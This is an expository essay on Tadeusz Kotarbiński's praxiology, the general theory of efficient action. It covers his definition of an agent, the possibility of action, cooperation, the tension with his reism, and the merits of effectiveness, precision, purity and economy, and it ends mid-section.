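# Tadeusz Kotarbiński's praxiology: a general theory of efficient action

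## What praxiology is for and where it came from

Praxiology is a general theory of efficient action. The Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński (1886–1981) developed it most fully in *Traktat o dobrej robocie* ("Treatise on Good Work," 1955), published in English in 1965 as *Praxiology*. The theory applies equally to digging a trench, treating a patient and solving a problem in one's head. Kotarbiński wanted to know what such activities have in common as actions, and what makes one performance better than another when both have the same purpose. He called this kind of merit *sprawność*, which is usually translated as "efficiency" but is broader than the English word. *Sprawność* covers every practical merit of an action, including effectiveness (reaching the goal or getting nearer to it), economy, precision and the reliability of the means, but not whether the goal was worth pursuing.

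### From Lwów to the treatise

Kotarbiński took his doctorate in 1912 in Lwów, then an Austrian city and now Lviv in Ukraine. His main teacher was Kazimierz Twardowski, whose pupils formed the Lwów–Warsaw School of analytic philosophy, and he also attended courses by the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lvov-Warsaw School* entry. His dissertation was on the utilitarian ethics of Mill and Spencer. Zielinska (2008) recounts in *La praxéologie comme grammaire chez Tadeusz Kotarbinski* that he faulted both men for making claims about ethics before they had a rigorous account of action and its vocabulary. In much of his work over the next forty years, he tried to supply that account.

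In an early work, *Szkice praktyczne* ("Practical Sketches", 1913), Kotarbiński asked how much of a result is a person's own doing. He considered a baker who kneads dough, shapes it and puts it in the oven, where it rises and bakes by itself, and a doctor who injects serum into a child with diphtheria and leaves the rest to the serum and the child's body. Maciaszek (2023), in *Normatywny aspekt działania we wczesnych pracach Tadeusza Kotarbińskiego*, traces Kotarbiński's attempt to separate the person's contribution from the work of nature. The movement of the hand cannot be the starting point, because the arm is already a lever that a muscle drives, and the muscle contracts automatically once something happens in a nerve. Kotarbiński supposed that a purely personal contribution existed, but he admitted that he could not isolate it and gave up the distinction. The definition of an agent in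 the treatise is a later attempt at the same problem.

On 25 April 1918 Kotarbiński gave a lecture at the University of Warsaw, "On Philosophy Great and Small". He advised his audience to stop building grand syntheses and to practise a "small philosophy" that would help to reform intellectual work. *The Polish School of Praxiology* (Bukała and Gasparski, 2022) draws on his students' later accounts, which describe disappointment at first and then long hours over the meanings of words. Praxiology is small philosophy in its method, since so much of it consists in fixing what "agent", "tool" or "product" means, but its scope is broad. Kotarbiński acknowledged this. He insisted that his writings formed a system and begged his readers not to call him an eclectic.

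Kotarbiński began the project before he named it. Miller (2003), in *Prakseologia jako nauka ogólna*, dates his first official use of "praxiology" to the Polish philosophical congress of 1923 in Lwów, where he called for a separate discipline, a "theory of the act". He described his booklet *Czyn* ("The Act", 1934) as an embryonic outline. He wrote the treatise itself in the 1940s, under the German occupation, while teaching at the clandestine university. He could choose his subjects freely there, and he returned to the study of action. His wife, the philosopher Janina Kotarbińska, recalled that he explained the choice with a French saying that one always returns to one's first love.

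By the time the book appeared, Poland had a government whose Marxist ideology glorified labour. The *Préface* to the French translation places the book in that setting and describes Kotarbiński as a guide as well as an analyst, who wanted his compatriots to work well and waste less time. He also praised Marx's *Capital* as a rich source of praxiological ideas. But this practical concern is older than the regime. Zielinska connects it with nineteenth-century Polish positivism, a movement of intellectuals who hoped to improve the lives of the poorest classes through education and patient "organic work".

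### Three tasks

Kotarbiński sets out the aims of praxiology in the opening chapter, titled *Chapitre I. Les objectifs de la praxéologie* in the French translation. The main one is to formulate and justify norms of efficient work, both recommendations and warnings, that are as general as possible while still giving usable advice. "Make haste slowly" is general enough, but "write clearly enough to reread it without difficulty" is too specific. The norms must apply to groups as well as individuals, and to mental as well as manual work, as with the advice to plan the stages beforehand, which is good for both a mathematician and a digger.

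Praxiology should also explain how skills improve or decay, what phases they go through, and what causes the change. Kotarbiński calls this the dynamics of progress, and he applies it both to the history of whole crafts and societies and to the life of one person learning to do something. He returns to both in a late chapter, *Chapitre XV. Dynamiques du perfectionnement*, where he comments on the aphorism that all progress is a detachment. He suggests that anyone who acquires a new skill gets free of some hindrance or limit.

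The remaining task is to describe the elements and forms of action analytically. The elements are agents, materials, means, methods, goals and products. The forms are the ways in which acts combine. Runners in a relay race, for example, act one after another, while players in an orchestra act together. Kotarbiński also makes ordinary vocabulary more precise. In everyday Polish, "work" can mean a physical thing, such as the building that builders put up, or a change, such as the end of an epidemic thanks to doctors. He keeps "product" for the thing and uses a separate term, here "result", for the event or change. He notes that criminal lawyers had similar trouble with the word "agent", because a just sentence for a fire depends on knowing who caused it, and the candidates may include someone who merely failed to put it out.

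Kotarbiński explicitly ranks norms first among praxiology's tasks. He considers the study of progress fully justified only as preparation for the norms, and the description of elements and forms subordinate to both. The treatise, however, begins with the description, then turns to the norms and ends with some remarks on progress. Kotarbiński says he would be glad if the book contributed at least to describing and classifying, so he was most confident of delivering the part he ranked lowest. Piotr Makowski, in *The Virtues and Vices of Kotarbiński's Praxiology*, argues that the theory is best understood as analytic action theory and not as a "science". The description of action supports this reading well. The norms support it less, because norms of efficiency need evidence about what works.

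### Why "often" and seldom "always"

Kotarbiński wants praxiology to draw its evidence from practical experience, either by observing people at work directly or by using generalisations that others have already made. He expects few universal laws from either source, because what works depends on circumstances. Most results will hold only "under a small quantifier", a Polish logicians' phrase for "some" as opposed to "all", and the praxiologist must usually settle for regularities that often hold. These can still be worth having if they are persistent enough to point, on reflection, to a real connection between a change in the action and a change in the product.

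Kotarbiński takes examples from beginners. A child learning to write generally bends the index finger into an angle and presses too hard. A novice rider pushes the feet too far into the stirrups, and hardly anyone lies correctly in the water at the first swimming lesson. He concludes that the "natural" first attempt tends to be a bad one, so the learner has to get rid of a clumsy habit before acquiring a good one. He also quotes a letter from a blind brush maker who reached her daily quota sooner after dropping two useless movements.

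None of this is systematic evidence. Kotarbiński gives no frequencies, and a claim that something happens "often" is hard to refute with a counterexample. But he does test inherited wisdom. Proverbs condense experience, and the praxiologist has to extract the general idea from the image and then check it. "Strike while the iron is hot" means that one should shape a material at the opportune moment, which is hard to deny. He rejects outright the sayings that recommend putting work off. "All beginnings are difficult" is only partly true, since the first steps of a mountain walk are easy and the difficulty comes higher up. He treats fables the same way. In one, a bear uses a paving stone to kill a fly on its sleeping friend's face and kills the friend too. Kotarbiński restates the moral as the principle that an action that removes an obstacle by destroying its own goal is contrary to that goal.

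Manuals and histories of particular skills are even richer sources of general principles. A chess manual recommends attacking two pieces at once, and more generally it is useful to achieve two ends with one action. It also teaches that a threat can force the opponent to respond without being carried out; more generally, showing that one could act may replace the act. Kotarbiński draws on the history of medicine for the practices of testing risky procedures on substitutes (animals, corpses and dummies) and building lucky discoveries into routine, and for the observation that supervising a self-regulating process is often better than interfering with it.

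The closest approach to a general theory came from the engineers and managers who wrote on the organisation of work. Frederick Taylor advised splitting a complex metalworking job into the smallest possible parts, as Descartes had recommended for thinking. Henri Fayol held that a good plan has unity, continuity, flexibility and precision, which is also true of plans outside business. The Polish engineer Karol Adamiecki worked on scheduling, a problem for any set of simultaneous activities. Kotarbiński nevertheless declined to call their books praxiology, because the general ideas appear in them only sporadically, as by-products of a concern with the profitability of industrial firms. He found it strange that people had produced several sciences of language but no "grammar of action". He also used the comparison with grammar to answer the worry that very general maxims are bound to be banal.

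### Forerunners

The opening chapter names neither Louis Bourdeau nor Alfred Espinas, the two French authors usually placed at the start of the discipline's history. Bourdeau used the word *praxéologie* in 1882, in a classification of the sciences, for what he called the science of functions. In *Réponse à un appel*, Ostrowski (1967) established that this was eight years before Espinas used the word, and suggested that Espinas had picked it up from a journal's discussion of Bourdeau's book. Miller writes that Kotarbiński nevertheless regarded Espinas as the honorary father of praxiology. Kotarbiński traced the subject itself further back, to Charles Dunoyer's three volumes of 1845 on the freedom of labour. According to Ostrowski, that book contains principles of planning, saving effort and dividing labour, but they are lost among its many examples. Another precursor was the Spanish engineer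 Melitón Martín, who proposed a science of human work called "ponology" in the 1860s.

Kotarbiński came to Espinas's writings only when his own project was well under way, as Zielinska points out, so this list is not a chain of influence. In the opening chapter he gives more room to near-contemporaries. The Belgian philosopher Georges Hostelet compared the methods of the sciences with those of practical skills, and Kotarbiński quotes with approval his analysis of deliberate action, in which an agent must settle on a goal, take account of existing conditions and find means that suit both. The economist Eugen Slutsky had published a study of the concept of praxiology in Kiev in the 1920s. Alexander Bogdanov's *Tektology*, a Russian attempt at a universal science of organisation, was one of the few works to examine forms of action from a very general standpoint.

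### Between a theory of events and economics

Bogdanov and Slutsky also helped Kotarbiński decide where praxiology belongs among the sciences. Actions are events, and the people, tools and institutions involved in them make up complex wholes. Praxiology therefore depends on a more general discipline, which he calls the theory of complexes and events. Economics is narrower than praxiology and draws its basic concepts from it.

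One of Kotarbiński's examples shows how the level above supports a norm. Many organised wholes have a controlling part, such as the engine in a machine, the head of an animal or the management of a cooperative. Losing that part generally endangers the whole more than losing several other parts. This is a claim about complexes, and it holds whether or not anyone is acting. Kotarbiński uses the term "negative cooperation" for action in which the parties have conflicting aims. If one side in negative cooperation must destroy the other's organisation or equipment, the efficient course is therefore to attack the controlling part.

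Praxiology generalises concepts from economics. Economists have careful concepts of productivity, supply and demand, but they tailor them to their own field. A praxiologist can speak of productivity without measuring it in money. Praxiology also draws on the theory of complexes and events, but no finished version of that theory existed, so Kotarbiński had to work out its foundations for his own use as he went along.

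### The other praxeology

Working independently of Kotarbiński, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, a native of Lwów, also built a general theory of action, which he called praxeology. His *Epistemological Problems of Economics* similarly treats economics as the best-developed part of a general theory of human action. Murray Rothbard, an American follower of Mises, stressed the common ground between the two theories in Liberty Fund's *Rothbard, Lange, Mises, and Praxeology*. Both are general theories of rational action, though Kotarbiński puts more weight on efficiency and on hostile action.

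Mises and Kotarbiński disagreed about how we can know a general theory of action. Mises held that the categories of action are "uniquely determined by the logical structure of the human mind" (quoted by Bukała and Gasparski). He thought anyone who understands what it is to act can deduce the theorems, as in logic or mathematics, and that experience can neither confirm nor refute them. Kotarbiński assumed no such categories. He generalised from what riders, brush-makers and chess players do, and expected his generalisations to have exceptions.

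Kotarbiński's praxiology also differs from Mises's in purpose. Its main task is to provide norms, which Mises wanted to keep out of his science. Kotarbiński thought of praxiology as a general methodology, whereas Mises's theory serves mainly as the foundation of economics. Because research is a kind of action, a theory of efficient action covers the intellectual work of developing every other discipline, including economics.

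Bukała and Gasparski also write that praxeology is value-neutral for Mises, with ethics entering only in the choice of goals, while the Polish school requires an action to be ethical as well as effective and efficient. Kotarbiński himself was closer to Mises on this point than his followers are. Bukała and Gasparski concede that he never stated the ethical requirement explicitly, and Miller reports that he confined praxiological evaluation to purely practical merits.

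### Reism

Kotarbiński's reism also bears on the treatise. Reism is the view that only concrete things exist, and that events, properties and relations do not. On this view, two people can love each other, but there is no such thing as the love between them. Nouns such as "love" are apparent names, or "onomatoids" (a term explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and a sentence containing one is at best shorthand for a sentence about things. Bukała and Gasparski deny that praxiology needs reism as a premise, but a reist who defines an agent as the agent of an event must still explain what that definition is about.

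## Who is the agent of an event, and what an agent can do

Kotarbiński starts from three everyday acts. A railwayman pushes a lever and a pair of rails shifts to one side. Someone presses a button and a lift starts. Someone strikes a piano key and a listener hears a note. In each case, a person deliberately presses on something, and the pressure causes something to happen later to a thing (people count as things here). Zaręba (2012), in *Reizm Tadeusza Kotarbińskiego a prakseologiczna koncepcja sprawstwa*, finds four concepts in this passage: the agent, the free impulse (the deliberate pressure), the result, and the causal link between impulse and result.

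### The definition of an agent

Kotarbiński's *Abecadło praktyczności* ("The ABC of Practicality", 1972) contains a full definition, which Drelich (2019), in *Polityka jako „dobra robota”, czyli podstawy skutecznego przywództwa*, quotes before applying praxiology to politics. In English it comes to this. An individual S is the agent of an event Z, which happens at moment t_k, if and only if:

- S exerted a free pressure on something at an earlier moment t_0;
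- under a causal law about which events follow which, the pressure was a necessary component of a sufficient condition of Z; and
- that sufficient condition consisted only of the pressure and of circumstances existing at the same time.

Suppose a footballer scores from a free kick. The foot presses on the ball at t_0, and Z is the ball crossing the line a second later. The goal also depends on a properly inflated ball, calm air and a goalkeeper standing too far to one side. Given the laws of nature, these circumstances are sufficient for the goal together with the kick but not without it, so the footballer is the agent of the goal. The colour of the player's boots is also a circumstance at t_0, but it makes no difference to the outcome. Kotarbiński makes the same distinction with an electric lamp, where turning the switch is an essential component of the condition for the lamp lighting up,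 but the gleam of the switch is not.

The clause about time excludes the goalkeeper's dive from the condition, because at t_0 the goalkeeper has not yet dived. The circumstances at t_0 therefore suffice for the goal only if they already determine which way the goalkeeper will go. Kotarbiński accepts this consequence in the chapter on collective action (*Chapitre VII. L’action collective* in the French translation), where he grants that he is assuming determinism, the thesis that free impulses are themselves effects of earlier causes. An impulse is free if the agent exerted it because he wanted to, even though it has earlier causes.

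He makes this admission while answering critics. In the case they dispute, one team devises a way of blasting rock, another lays the dynamite, and one man closes the electric circuit. The critics complained that the definition makes the man at the switch the agent and leaves out the people who did nearly all the work. Kotarbiński replies that the man is the agent of the explosion, as anyone would say, but that the teams, whose impulses came earlier, are agents of it too. The circumstances in which they acted already included whatever would later cause the man to close the circuit. He calls the teams indirect agents and the man the direct agent. The principal agent is whoever overcame the greatest difficulty, who is often not the direct agent.

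Apart from the free impulse, this is a general analysis of causation. In his 1960 paper "The Concept of Action", Kotarbiński applies it to a grain of pollen landing on a pistil. The landing causes the fruit because it is an essential part of a set of simultaneous events that determine the fruit under the laws of plant embryology. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie published a very similar analysis in 1965, and English-speaking philosophers usually know the idea as his "INUS condition".

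The definition also avoids a problem that Kotarbiński could not solve in 1913, when he tried to separate a baker's contribution from that of the oven and the yeast. He no longer needs to separate them, because the baker is the agent of the loaf's rising as long as the kneading was needed, even if the oven does most of the work.

Free impulses include more than muscular pushes. A boy who lets go of a kite string exerts what Kotarbiński treats as a negative pressure, and someone who adds up figures in his head makes an inner effort of attention. The 1972 wording, which refers to pressure "on something", fits mental arithmetic rather badly. In *Chapitre XIV. L’activité intellectuelle*, he holds that even bodily acts have a mental element, since the agent is aware of the goal of his movements. He therefore refuses to divide human actions sharply into manual and mental ones, though one can still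 sort them by how much thinking they involve.

### The elements of a simple act

A simple act contains a single free impulse. *Abecadło praktyczności* lists seven elements of any action: agent, material, product, free impulse, circumstances, effect and goal. Kotarbiński illustrates several of them with the example of Jan, who uses a nutcracker to crack a nut. The whole nut is the material and the cracked nut is the product. The splitting of the shell and the scattering of crumbs are results. Results can be changes, as here, or states, such as a room's staying warm, but for Kotarbiński a cause is always a change.

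Kotarbiński defines tools, in *Chapitre IV. Outils et contenants*, as objects that people make from external material to supply energy or to pass pressure from one thing to another. A pulley passes the pressure on unchanged, a lever increases it, and a mute on a violin string reduces it. A match thrown into straw releases energy that was already there. A nutcracker is a tool, but a stone used to crack a nut on a particular occasion is not a tool in general, because nobody made it for that purpose. Hands and jaws are only "pseudo-tools", since they belong to the agent's body.

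Some acts involve no contact between agent and material, even through a tool. Someone who opens a curtain before dawn brings it about that sunlight later falls on the opposite wall, without pressing on either the wall or the rays. An umbrella, by contrast, keeps something off the material. The definition covers both cases because it requires only that the agent press on something, which need not be the material. But these cases rule out the common view that an act is accomplished when the impulse reaches the material. Kotarbiński instead allows us to say that the act is accomplished either at the moment of the impulse or when the result occurs and the material becomes a product.

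### Events that would have happened anyway

A bell-ringer who pulls the rope is the agent of the sound, because the other circumstances would not produce it without him. A child in a moving train may push on the carriage wall with all his strength to make the train go forward, and a sorcerer may beat a drum during an eclipse to drive the shadow off the moon. The train moves and the shadow leaves, as they intended, but neither is the agent, because the train's momentum and the motion of the heavenly bodies are enough to produce these events.

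In a harder case, Anna and Piotr push a stalled car, each hard enough to move it alone. Whether they are agents depends on what "a sufficient condition" means. If it means the whole situation at the time, including both pushes, neither push is needed and the car moves without an agent. If it means any set of circumstances that is enough to move the car, we can choose a set without Anna's push, in which Piotr's is needed, or one without Piotr's, in which Anna's is needed. Both are then agents. The second reading gives the more sensible result, and it still excludes the child, whose push is not needed in any sufficient set.

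Polish has no articles, so the wording does not settle the matter. Kotarbiński sometimes favors the other reading. In a passage that Zaręba quotes, a gust of wind tears off a roof tile and the tile breaks a window. Kotarbiński concludes that without the gust the window would have stayed whole, which follows only if nothing else was about to break it. One could also describe the event more precisely, as the car moving off at exactly that speed, which needed both pushes. This makes Anna and Piotr agents of the exact speed, but it leaves open who got the car moving at all.

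### Omissions

A traveller keeps chatting in the waiting room and misses his train. Kotarbiński counts him as the agent of his staying behind, even though he wanted to catch the train, because he chatted deliberately and that made him miss it. An agent therefore has to want the impulse, in this case the chatting, but not everything that results from it.

Deliberately doing nothing is also an act. Kotarbiński's examples are refusing to sign a document and leaving without a word, and he adds that an actor who stands silent and motionless on stage is still playing a part. Someone who faints just before signing exerts no impulse at that moment, but he may have settled the question earlier, perhaps in a conversation that seemed unimportant at the time.

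These cases strain the definition. If every cause is a change, it is unclear how the actor's standing still can be a cause. The traveller does do something, but it hardly matters what, since he would also have missed the train if he had been reading a newspaper. The definition may also count too many people as agents. Suppose a house burns while a fireman on duty plays cards and a neighbour, who can see the flames and has a hose, cooks dinner. Each freely does something else, and either could have put the fire out. A court would treat them differently because the fireman had a duty, but Kotarbiński's definition does not mention duty. A theory of efficiency can perhaps do without it, but Kotarbiński himself had used the example of justly sentencing someone for a fire to show why the word "agent" needs care.

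### Possibility of action

In *Chapitre V. La possibilité d'agir*, Kotarbiński distinguishes the internal possibility of acting from the external. A person has internal possibility when he has the strength, skill and knowledge to do the thing if he wanted to. He has external possibility when the circumstances, apart from his own impulse, neither guarantee the event nor rule it out. The crew of a submarine stuck on the seabed lack external possibility if every attempt to get out is bound to fail. The child in the train lacks it for the opposite reason, because the train will move whatever he does. The bell-ringer has it, since the bell will not ring by itself but will ring if he pulls.

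A full statement of possibility includes three times. At moment *a*, a person has the possibility of exerting an impulse at moment *b* so that something happens at moment *c*. For example, all day long a man has the possibility of setting his alarm clock that evening so that it rings the next morning. Moment *a* may coincide with *b* but cannot come after it, and *c* cannot come before *b*, since nobody is the agent of something that happened before his own impulse. Kotarbiński lets *b* and *c* coincide when the act is just exerting the impulse, but the 1972 definition requires the impulse to come before the event. Read strictly, that definition makes a person the agent of his own impulse only if an earlier impulse brought it about.

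Internal possibility begins only once the person has acquired the necessary strength and skill, but external possibility can reach back to the beginning of the person's life. Kotarbiński's determinism gives him a reason not to extend it further back. Before a person exists, all circumstances are external to that person, and if determinism is true, they already determine everything the person will do.

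Kotarbiński also warns against misplacing "not". Someone who can set the alarm can also refrain from setting it, and can make sure it does not ring. But someone who can make it ring loudly may be unable to make it ring softly, because some alarm clocks have only one volume.

External possibility ends at what Kotarbiński calls the decisive moment. If the last coach to Skolimów leaves at eleven, anyone not on board by then can no longer get there by coach that day. External possibility also ends when the agent succeeds. Once Jan has exerted the impulse that will produce an event, he can no longer bring about or prevent that event.

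Before the decisive moment, an agent usually has three options. Kotarbiński imagines Jan at the station in Skierniewice, waiting to travel to Warsaw, with several trains still to come. When a train arrives, he can take it, give up the journey, or wait to decide until the next one. Kotarbiński calls this the optimal possibility. Each train that leaves gives Jan fewer chances to postpone, and when the last one arrives he can only take it or give up the journey. An agent may also use the available options badly. Beginners at chess, for example, often lose because they do not see the moves open to them or which ones matter.

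People also give up possibilities on purpose. An experienced manager told Kotarbiński that he liked to send deputies with limited powers to meetings on confused and disputed subjects, so they could avoid committing themselves by pleading lack of authority.

Kotarbiński's account of possibility conflicts with the reading of his definition that made both Anna and Piotr agents when they push the car. He holds that whoever has performed an act must have had the external possibility of performing it. But Piotr's push is a circumstance external to Anna, and it already ensures that the car will move. She therefore lacks the external possibility of moving it, like the child in the train, and Piotr lacks it for the same reason. Kotarbiński can keep both the reading and the condition only if he weakens one of them.

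### Compound acts and cooperation

Most things worth doing take more than one impulse. In *Chapitre VI. L'acte complexe et ses différentes formes*, Kotarbiński calls a set of acts compound only if one act causes, enables, eases, hinders or foils another, or if two of them affect a third in one of these ways. Passing someone a knife and cutting bread with it make up a compound act. So do raising a hand to strike and catching that hand, or one person trying to concentrate and another making a noise behind them. Striking a piano key in one flat, switching on a lamp in another and driving a spade into the ground outside town do not make up a compound act, because they have no such connection.

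A compound act requires neither a common goal nor a second person. A violinist who presses the strings with one hand and bows with the other performs a compound act, as does a child who picks out a tune with one finger. Kotarbiński calls acts that overlap in time "chords", a term borrowed from music, and distinguishes them from sequences. Sequences make preparation possible. For example, Jan opens the door so that he can let the dog out, and soaps his face to make shaving easier.

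When several people are involved, Kotarbiński speaks of cooperation, which he defines for a pair. Jan and Piotr cooperate positively, with respect to a goal of Jan's and certain acts of Piotr's, if and only if those acts help Jan towards that goal. They cooperate negatively if the acts hinder Jan or, at the extreme, make his goal impossible. A driver who collects the passengers' tickets and hands them to the inspector cooperates positively with the inspector. A level-crossing keeper who lowers the barrier cooperates negatively with a motorist who wants to cross.

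The qualification "with respect to" matters because two people can help each other towards one goal and obstruct each other over another, or do both over the same goal by different acts. Help has two senses. Objectively, Piotr helps Jan if he makes Jan's task possible or easier, whether he means to or not. Subjectively, he helps if he tries to, even if he is clumsy and gets in the way. Kotarbiński uses whichever sense suits the problem.

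Kotarbiński also calls negative cooperation "struggle". Critics objected that this stretches the word too far, since in ordinary speech it suggests enmity. He answers that everyday usage should not restrict a theory, and that wrestlers try to pin each other without ill will.

For larger groups, Kotarbiński adds the condition that however one picks out a smaller group within the whole, some member of it must help, or receive help from, someone outside it. This excludes a group of four in which A and B help each other, and so do M and N, but the pairs have nothing to do with one another. Everyone in the group helps someone in it, yet the four do not cooperate. In modern terms, the graph that links any two people when one helps the other must be connected.

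One person can also act through another. When A commands and B obeys, B's free impulse is a result of A's action. Coercion is a special case in which A arranges for refusal to have bad consequences for B, such as losing his livelihood. Someone who obeys under threat therefore still acts on a free impulse in Kotarbiński's sense. Drelich extends the idea to free impulses that come from social groups and institutions. But an agent is by definition an individual, so an institution's act has to consist of the connected acts of its members.

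### Does the theory need events?

The definition of an agent refers to events, which Kotarbiński's reism rules out. He usually avoids such references by paraphrasing. "Yesterday at noon the fact of Jan's illness obtained" becomes "Yesterday at noon Jan was ill", which doesn't mention a fact. Zaręba tries to paraphrase the theory of action in the same way.

Zaręba paraphrases single cases fairly well. For the gust that broke the window, she writes that the pane broke because the air moved. "Because" joins two sentences about things and names nothing. She leaves open whether this captures what Kotarbiński meant by a cause, since he supplied no such paraphrase. The general definition is much harder to paraphrase because it refers to any event, some sufficient condition and some law, and a reist has only names of things to put in those places. Zaręba marks several phrases in her attempts with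 question marks.

Some of the theory's distinctions also disappear in translation into reist language. "Agent" names a person, so it can stay. "Free impulse" has to become something like "a freely behaving body", but Kotarbiński also believed that a person is a body, so both terms then refer to Jan pressing the button. The distinction between result and product is also lost, because Kotarbiński expressly refuses to call any physical body a result. Zaręba concludes that Kotarbiński's theory of action may be one of the stronger arguments against reism. By 1958 Kotarbiński had reduced reism to a programme for removing names such as "free impulse" and "result" wherever possible, which he hoped would eventually succeed, but he did not carry it out for praxiology.

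Maciaszek (2016), in *The Notion of Action in Kotarbiński’s Praxeology*, also finds that reism cannot be maintained here, because Kotarbiński treats actions as made up of parts and does not indicate how to reduce those parts to things. Maciaszek proposes to admit events as existing objects and to restate the theory in the terms of the American philosopher Donald Davidson, which would simplify a very complicated network of concepts. Davidson had used ordinary inferences to argue that events exist. For example, "Jan rang the bell loudly at noon" implies "Jan rang the bell". This is easy to explain if the first sentence is about an event that was a ringing of the bell by Jan, was loud and took place at noon.

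The two theories are similar but count events differently. For Davidson, Jan's pulling the rope and his ringing the bell are one event under two descriptions, a movement of his arm that we can also describe by its effects. Kotarbiński counts the impulse and the result as two events and includes both in the act, so he needs two answers to the question of when an act is accomplished. On Davidson's view, the person who opened the curtain finished acting before dawn, though we can describe the act as lighting up the wall only after sunrise. Like Kotarbiński, Davidson holds that someone can be the agent of something he did not intend, provided that what he did was intentional under some description.

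Defenders of praxiology can rightly reply that it never depended on reism, because neither the definition of an agent nor the account of possibility uses the premise that only things exist. Someone who believes in events can accept both unchanged. But defenders who reply this way concede Maciaszek's point about events, and Kotarbiński is still left with two doctrines that he did not reconcile.

Zaręba (2017) compares Kotarbiński with analytic philosophers on the problem of agency, partly because Polish philosophy of action is still little known among them. One of their main disputes is whether, when someone acts, the cause is an event or the person. Kotarbiński agrees with Davidson that it is an event. For Kotarbiński, that event is an impulse, and the agent is the person whose impulse it was. E. J. Lowe, a British metaphysician, held that the person causes the resulting event directly. Zaręba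 pointed out in an earlier article that even Lowe's view would not suit a reist, because what the person causes is still an event.

Kotarbiński's position also shares a well-known problem with Davidson's side of the dispute. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. He lets go because he wants to, but not deliberately. Kotarbiński considers an impulse free if the agent exerted it because he wanted to. He counts releasing a kite string as a free impulse, and by the same test the climber's slip seems to count too. Requiring the agent to be aware of his goal does not clearly help, since the climber knows what he wants. To exclude the slip, Kotarbiński would have to say how a wish must bring about a movement for the movement to be free.

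## What makes an action efficient

Kotarbiński's concepts of agent, impulse and result apply to bad work as well as good. He writes in *Chapitre VIII. Les valeurs pratiques de l'action* that he developed them only as an introduction to evaluating acts. The chapter deals with practical merits and sets moral value aside from the start.

### Effectiveness

In the simplest case, an action is effective if it reaches its goal. Someone who needs to be in a certain town by a certain hour, and takes a train that arrives in time, has acted effectively. But many useful acts don't reach the goal by themselves. Suppose a man wants to cut off a branch and his first stroke goes only halfway through. The branch is still on the tree, but it will now come off more easily. Kotarbiński therefore counts the stroke as partly effective, and widens the definition to include acts of this kind. With respect to a given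 goal, an act is:

- effective if it achieves the goal, or makes it possible or easier to achieve;
- counter-effective if it foils the goal or makes it harder to achieve;
- neutral if it does neither; and
- ineffective if it is either counter-effective or neutral.

Whether an act is effective, neutral or counter-effective depends on the goal we judge it by. If a traveller drinks a beer while waiting for his train, the act is effective for quenching his thirst and neutral for his journey. If it made him miss the train, it would be counter-effective for the journey. Kotarbiński even allows us to call an act effective with respect to an event that nobody wanted, but we normally judge an act by the agent's goal.

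Effectiveness and counter-effectiveness also come in degrees. If two climbing parties fail to reach a summit but one gets closer, that party acted more effectively. "Closer" has to mean that the rest of the task is easier, since a party may be a short distance from the summit but on a ridge with no way through.

### Precision and purity

Kotarbiński says that someone performs a task more precisely the less the product differs from its model. The model may be a physical object, such as a suit that a tailor has to copy, or a set of requirements, such as a building plan or the curriculum that a new textbook has to follow. The tailor can copy the suit more or less closely, but some tasks, such as signing a cheque, can't be done to a greater or lesser degree.

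This definition doesn't specify which respects matter when judging precision, as a joke elsewhere in Kotarbiński's treatise shows. A customer orders an exact copy of an old suit, and the tailor delivers a new one with a patch sewn on in the same place. The copy is extremely precise, but the customer wanted it to match in cut and size, not in wear.

A product can serve minor goals besides its main one. A florist who sells a rose has met the main goal, but may also add greenery and a ribbon. Kotarbiński treats serving these minor goals as a separate merit, but finds no established word for it.

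Purity is freedom from features that clash with the main goal or the minor ones. A pupil's fair copy may contain the same text as the rough version, but it lacks the crossings-out and ink blots. Some impurities remain because nobody worked the material enough, like the muddy taste of a badly cleaned fish. Others come from the work itself, like the tacking threads that a tailor forgets to remove. One can therefore keep a place clean by dirtying it as little as possible, which Kotarbiński recommends to visitors at Polish spas, or by cleaning it as much as possible, which he recommends to the management.

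### Economy

Kotarbiński treats economy as purity in the action itself. The unwanted features are now losses, which include time, space, materials, money and the agent's own energy. Small losses alone do not make an action economical, because economy depends on the relation between the losses and the value of the product. It takes two forms, which he defines by comparing actions:

- Action A is **more productive** than action B, with respect to a given kind of value and a given kind of loss, if and only if, for equal losses, A's product gains more value through A than B's product gains through B.
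- Action A is **thriftier** than action B, with respect to a given kind of value and a given kind of loss, if and only if, for equal value gained by the two products through A and B, A involves smaller losses.

Only the value an action adds to a product counts, so when a jeweller polishes a diamond, the value the stone already had is excluded. Value and loss can be in different units. For example, one can compare two meals by their nutritional value and their cost in money, as long as one uses the same measures for both.

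Suppose four carpenters make identical shelves, so that the number of shelves can stand for the value of the product.

| Carpenter | Shelves | Hours | Metres of board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Piotr | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Ewa | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Jan | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Anna is more productive than Piotr with respect to both hours and board, since she makes two more shelves from the same amounts. Ewa is thriftier with time than Anna, and they use equal amounts of board. Jan makes as many shelves as Anna with four metres less board, but takes an hour longer. He is thriftier than she is with board and less thrifty with time, and we cannot determine from the definitions which of them worked more economically overall.

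We can use prices to decide between the two ways. If an hour of work costs 30 złotys and a metre of board costs 20, Anna's shelves cost 550 złotys and Jan's cost 500. If an hour costs 100 złotys, hers cost 900 and his cost 920. Jan's way is cheaper whenever an hour costs less than four metres of board.

The two definitions also don't cover cases where both the value and the losses differ. Ewa makes more shelves than Piotr in less time, so she is clearly more economical with time, but neither definition applies to their hours. One could add a rule that more value for smaller losses is always better, or compare ratios (2.5 shelves an hour against 1.6). Kotarbiński's remark that economy depends on the relation between losses and value suggests using ratios, but they require real measurements of both.

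Kotarbiński knows that such measurements are often unavailable. It is easy to count hours or manufactured items, but hard to measure how much an operation improved a patient's health or how much a painful treatment exhausted the nervous system. Different values of a product may also conflict. A paper industry specialist told him why Polish shops had sold only very poor blotting paper until 1952. Good blotting paper has to be soft, which requires slow processing at one stage, but the factories had an interest in producing as many sheets as possible.

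A common measure such as money would be ideal, but Kotarbiński says there usually isn't one. The discovery of the law of gravitation may eventually have paid for itself through technical applications, but it also enlightened people, which can't be measured in money. In such cases, he says, we have to rely on intuition and a subjective scale. Comparisons of economy are therefore precise within one kind of value and one kind of loss, but much less precise for the overall judgments people usually want.

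### Other merits, and how they combine

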